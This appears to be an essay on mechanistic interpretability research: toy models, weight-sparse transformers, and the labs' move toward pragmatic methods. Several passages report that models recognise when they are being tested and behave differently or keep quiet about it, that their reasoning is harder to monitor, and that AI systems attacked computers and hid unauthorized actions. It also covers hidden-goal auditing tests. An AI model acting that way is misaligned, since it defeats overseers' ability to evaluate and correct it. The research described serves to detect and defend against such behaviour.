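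Casper's main point in 2023 was that toy problems remove the hardest step in reverse-engineering a network, which is thinking of the right hypothesis about its algorithm. Casper compared this step to writing a program from examples of what it should do. Researchers who choose a simple task they know how to solve start with most of the hypothesis. This is a fair criticism of the study of names in GPT-2 small, where the researchers picked the task. It applies less to induction heads, because Anthropic trained the two-layer models on ordinary text and did not set out to teach them copying.

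Casper also posed two puzzles. In each, people had to study a small trained network and work out the rule used to label its training data. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published solutions to both within a few months. They had not chosen the rules, so their solutions are decent evidence that people can reverse-engineer an unfamiliar algorithm, at least in a small network.

The field also lacked benchmarks. Räuker and colleagues supported an earlier proposal to plant a flaw in a model and see whether an interpretability method helps someone find it. Researchers have since run such tests. Google DeepMind's December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives one example, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a language model and researchers who did not know the goal tried to uncover it. A two-layer attention-only model would be no use for such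 a test because it can barely produce coherent text.

Räuker and colleagues saw value in exploratory work and accepted that toy models can provide specific insights. They also noted that studying one network in depth is more likely to produce general findings if different networks learn similar concepts. The case for attention-only models also depends on networks being similar in this way.

### Nanda's case, and two modest uses

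Neel Nanda made the best-known case for small language models in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts from late 2022 and early 2023. To help others work on the problems, he trained and released models with one to four layers, some attention-only and some with MLPs. He argued that such models are much easier to analyse than large ones but still learn from real text, unlike a network trained on an invented task. Induction heads were his main example of a discovery in small models that carried over to large ones.

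His main worry was that other discoveries would not carry over to larger models. A researcher could spend months on a quirk of two-layer models without being able to tell from the small model that it was a quirk. The remedy is to check each finding in a larger model early. This takes little work when the finding comes with a behavioural test, as induction heads do, but a lot when it consists of a diagram of weights.

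Small models are also useful for teaching. ARENA, a training programme for people who want to work on AI safety, has students find induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model and then confirm the circuit from the weights. The model runs quickly on modest hardware, and students can compare their answer with a known one. The drawback is that they practise on a model that is unusually easy to break down into parts they can understand.

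Researchers use the same models to check new tools. They used two-layer attention-only models, where they knew roughly what to expect, to test causal scrubbing, susceptibilities and a new measure of the connections between heads. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* likewise tests Anthropic's circuit tracing on a mechanism that was already known.

Small models with known circuits are better for rejecting interpretability tools than for validating them. The original composition score, for instance, missed one of two known previous-token heads. A tool that recovers a known circuit may still fail on an unknown one, and its users may have adjusted it until it gave the expected answer. Such a test is close to the easy testing that Räuker and colleagues criticized.

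### Removing weights instead of layers

In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI published a different way to make a transformer simple enough to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues kept the MLP layers but set all except the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

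In an ordinary transformer, each MLP neuron takes input from every dimension of the residual stream. If the stream has 2,000 dimensions and only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a neuron takes input from two of them on average, and a researcher can list its connections. A neuron with so few connections is also less likely to combine unrelated features.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another was to choose between one closing bracket and two, depending on how deeply a list was nested. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the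 same training loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine parts: five dimensions of the residual stream, two MLP neurons, and one channel each for matching and for copying in an attention head. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The head uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text. If the text opened with a double mark, the copied value is positive and the model writes a double mark.

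This is a complete account of a small behaviour in a model with MLP layers, which Elhage and colleagues could not give in 2021. It uses their division of a head into QK and OV circuits and explains why the head attends where it does.

The bracket circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the earlier tokens. If an open bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0, two open brackets average 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The researchers therefore predicted that long lists would cause the model to close too few brackets, and they did.

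A weight-sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same capability. Larger models gave a better trade-off between capability and readable circuits, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In December 2025, Google DeepMind acknowledged progress on models designed to be interpretable but saw no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

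Weight-sparse transformers include MLP layers, the most serious omission from the 2021 models, but findings from them may also fail to transfer to ordinary models. A model trained with so few nonzero weights may solve a task differently from an ordinary model, just as an attention head may do different work when there are no MLP layers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to address this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two at each layer, but their results were preliminary. They also chose the 20 tasks themselves, so Casper's objection applies here too.

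### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Nanda now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. By the time Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully. He thought detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, would be a real help if researchers combined it with other methods.

In December 2025, the team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, finds a task on current models that can stand in for it, and measures progress on that task.

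One of the team's main examples came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team recorded its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user, and took the difference:

v = activations(test) − activations(real user)

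When they subtracted this vector during the tests, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this one pair of prompts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the day after the announcement, Nanda said that the pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless here.

The example shows that a crude method can solve an urgent problem, but the case was favourable because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to suppress and could write a prompt for it. Google DeepMind's researchers found sparse autoencoders more useful when they did not know what to look for. Autoencoders had revealed, for instance, that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person or thing.

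The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and regretted its approach. At first the researchers measured how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations, without knowing what accuracy would be good enough. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but it generally did not.

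They also listed obstacles to reverse-engineering that remained despite more work on autoencoders. Features may be in superposition across several layers. The errors in reconstructed activations show no sign of disappearing. When a researcher removes one part of a model, other parts also compensate. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads took over when researchers removed the name mover heads.

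A companion post by Google DeepMind raises another difficulty. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer. The model runs once for each token, picks the token partly at random, and then reads it back as input. Path expansion and attribution graphs explain a single run. For a chain of 10,000 tokens, a researcher would first have to find out which runs mattered, and changing one token can change everything after it.

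The team still studies why a model behaved as it did, uses autoencoders to find possible explanations, and builds monitors that read a model's activations and need little compute. Researchers may also explore out of curiosity, usually for about two weeks, before looking for a task that can confirm what they found. But the team avoids aims that depend on complete explanations. If a model inserted a security flaw into important code, for example, the team would look for evidence of whether it did so deliberately or by mistake, instead of trying to prove that the model is safe in general.

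Google DeepMind argued that an additional researcher would probably achieve more with the pragmatic approach, and that ambitious work, too, should have to show results on practical tasks. But it did not call on everyone to stop reverse-engineering. It described this work as one bet among several and could not rule out that it would succeed with more time.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, on 3 December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these interact, much as Elhage and colleagues had set out to do. Over the previous year it had turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

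Lindsey's reasons concern new risks more than past disappointments. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

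Lindsey also concedes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) presented one such translation method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of the model under study to describe an activation vector in words and another copy to reconstruct the vector from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the information in the vector.

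Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They also tried it on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the method did better than those without it. Räuker and colleagues had asked for this kind of test in 2022.

However, their training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful explanation. The two copies could in principle develop a code that looks like an ordinary description but means something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

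On its website, Anthropic now describes mapping the mechanisms of models as the early work of its interpretability team. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but it works at several levels of abstraction, so its explanations no longer have to describe individual heads and neurons.

### Those who still want a full explanation

Casper, Nanda and Lindsey all co-authored the 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, so the disagreement over aims is between people who work together. Many of them still pursue the older goal. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a 2025 review of AI safety research, puts the number of full-time researchers in this area at 100 to 200 and lists Chris Olah, Lee Sharkey and Leo Gao among them.

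Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, answered Google DeepMind within days in a post called *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared mechanistic understanding to a debugger that lets a programmer inspect a program's whole internal state. He compared other methods to adding print statements and guessing. Inspecting the internal state matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. He also pointed to steady progress, with circuits becoming simpler and the tests of them stricter.

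Gao's progress came mainly from small models trained to be readable, so it is a better response to the criticism that the field has stood still than to the criticism that its methods will not work on large models. Cammarata's claim that most neurons in very large models are already readable would be a stronger response to the second criticism, if it holds up. Anthropic's fellowship programme also still supports work on neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

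Others object to judging research by its expected payoff. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. This is a good defence of basic research in general, but it gives much less reason to choose reverse-engineering over other kinds. Google DeepMind's team also allows for curiosity-driven research.

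The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, worries that a tool for putting a model's thoughts into words can invent thoughts the model didn't have. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, written partly in reply to Nanda and Gao, credits the pragmatic side with tying research to real behaviour and data, but argues that each side is missing something.

The two sides could at least agree on tests. In a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters returned to the safety aims that Elhage and colleagues set out in 2021 and proposed testing whether an explanation predicts a model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. The test could be applied to attribution graphs, steering vectors and the account of induction heads.

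### A poor starting point or an unreachable goal

The laboratories changed their aim because completely explaining large models seemed infeasible or too slow. This does not show that attention-only models were a bad place to start, because any team that began with GPT-2 in 2021 and hoped to explain it completely would have met the same difficulties with reasoning models in 2025.

Google DeepMind's list of obstacles includes self-repair, long chains of thought and superposition in the MLP layers. Researchers could have seen some signs of self-repair in small models, since a two-layer attention-only model can remain almost as accurate without its strongest induction head. They could not have used small models to anticipate the problem of long chains of thought, which hardly anyone was studying in 2021. Superposition in the MLP layers is the most direct objection to leaving those layers out.

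Even if a complete explanation of a model is achievable, attention-only models were not necessarily a good starting point. If Cammarata is right that most neurons can be read with better tools, then a complete explanation is more realistic than the laboratories now assume, and researchers might have reached it sooner by working on those tools. Attention-only models could not have helped them do so. The test for induction heads, however, would be useful even if nobody ever explains a whole model, because it identifies one mechanism without requiring an account of the rest.
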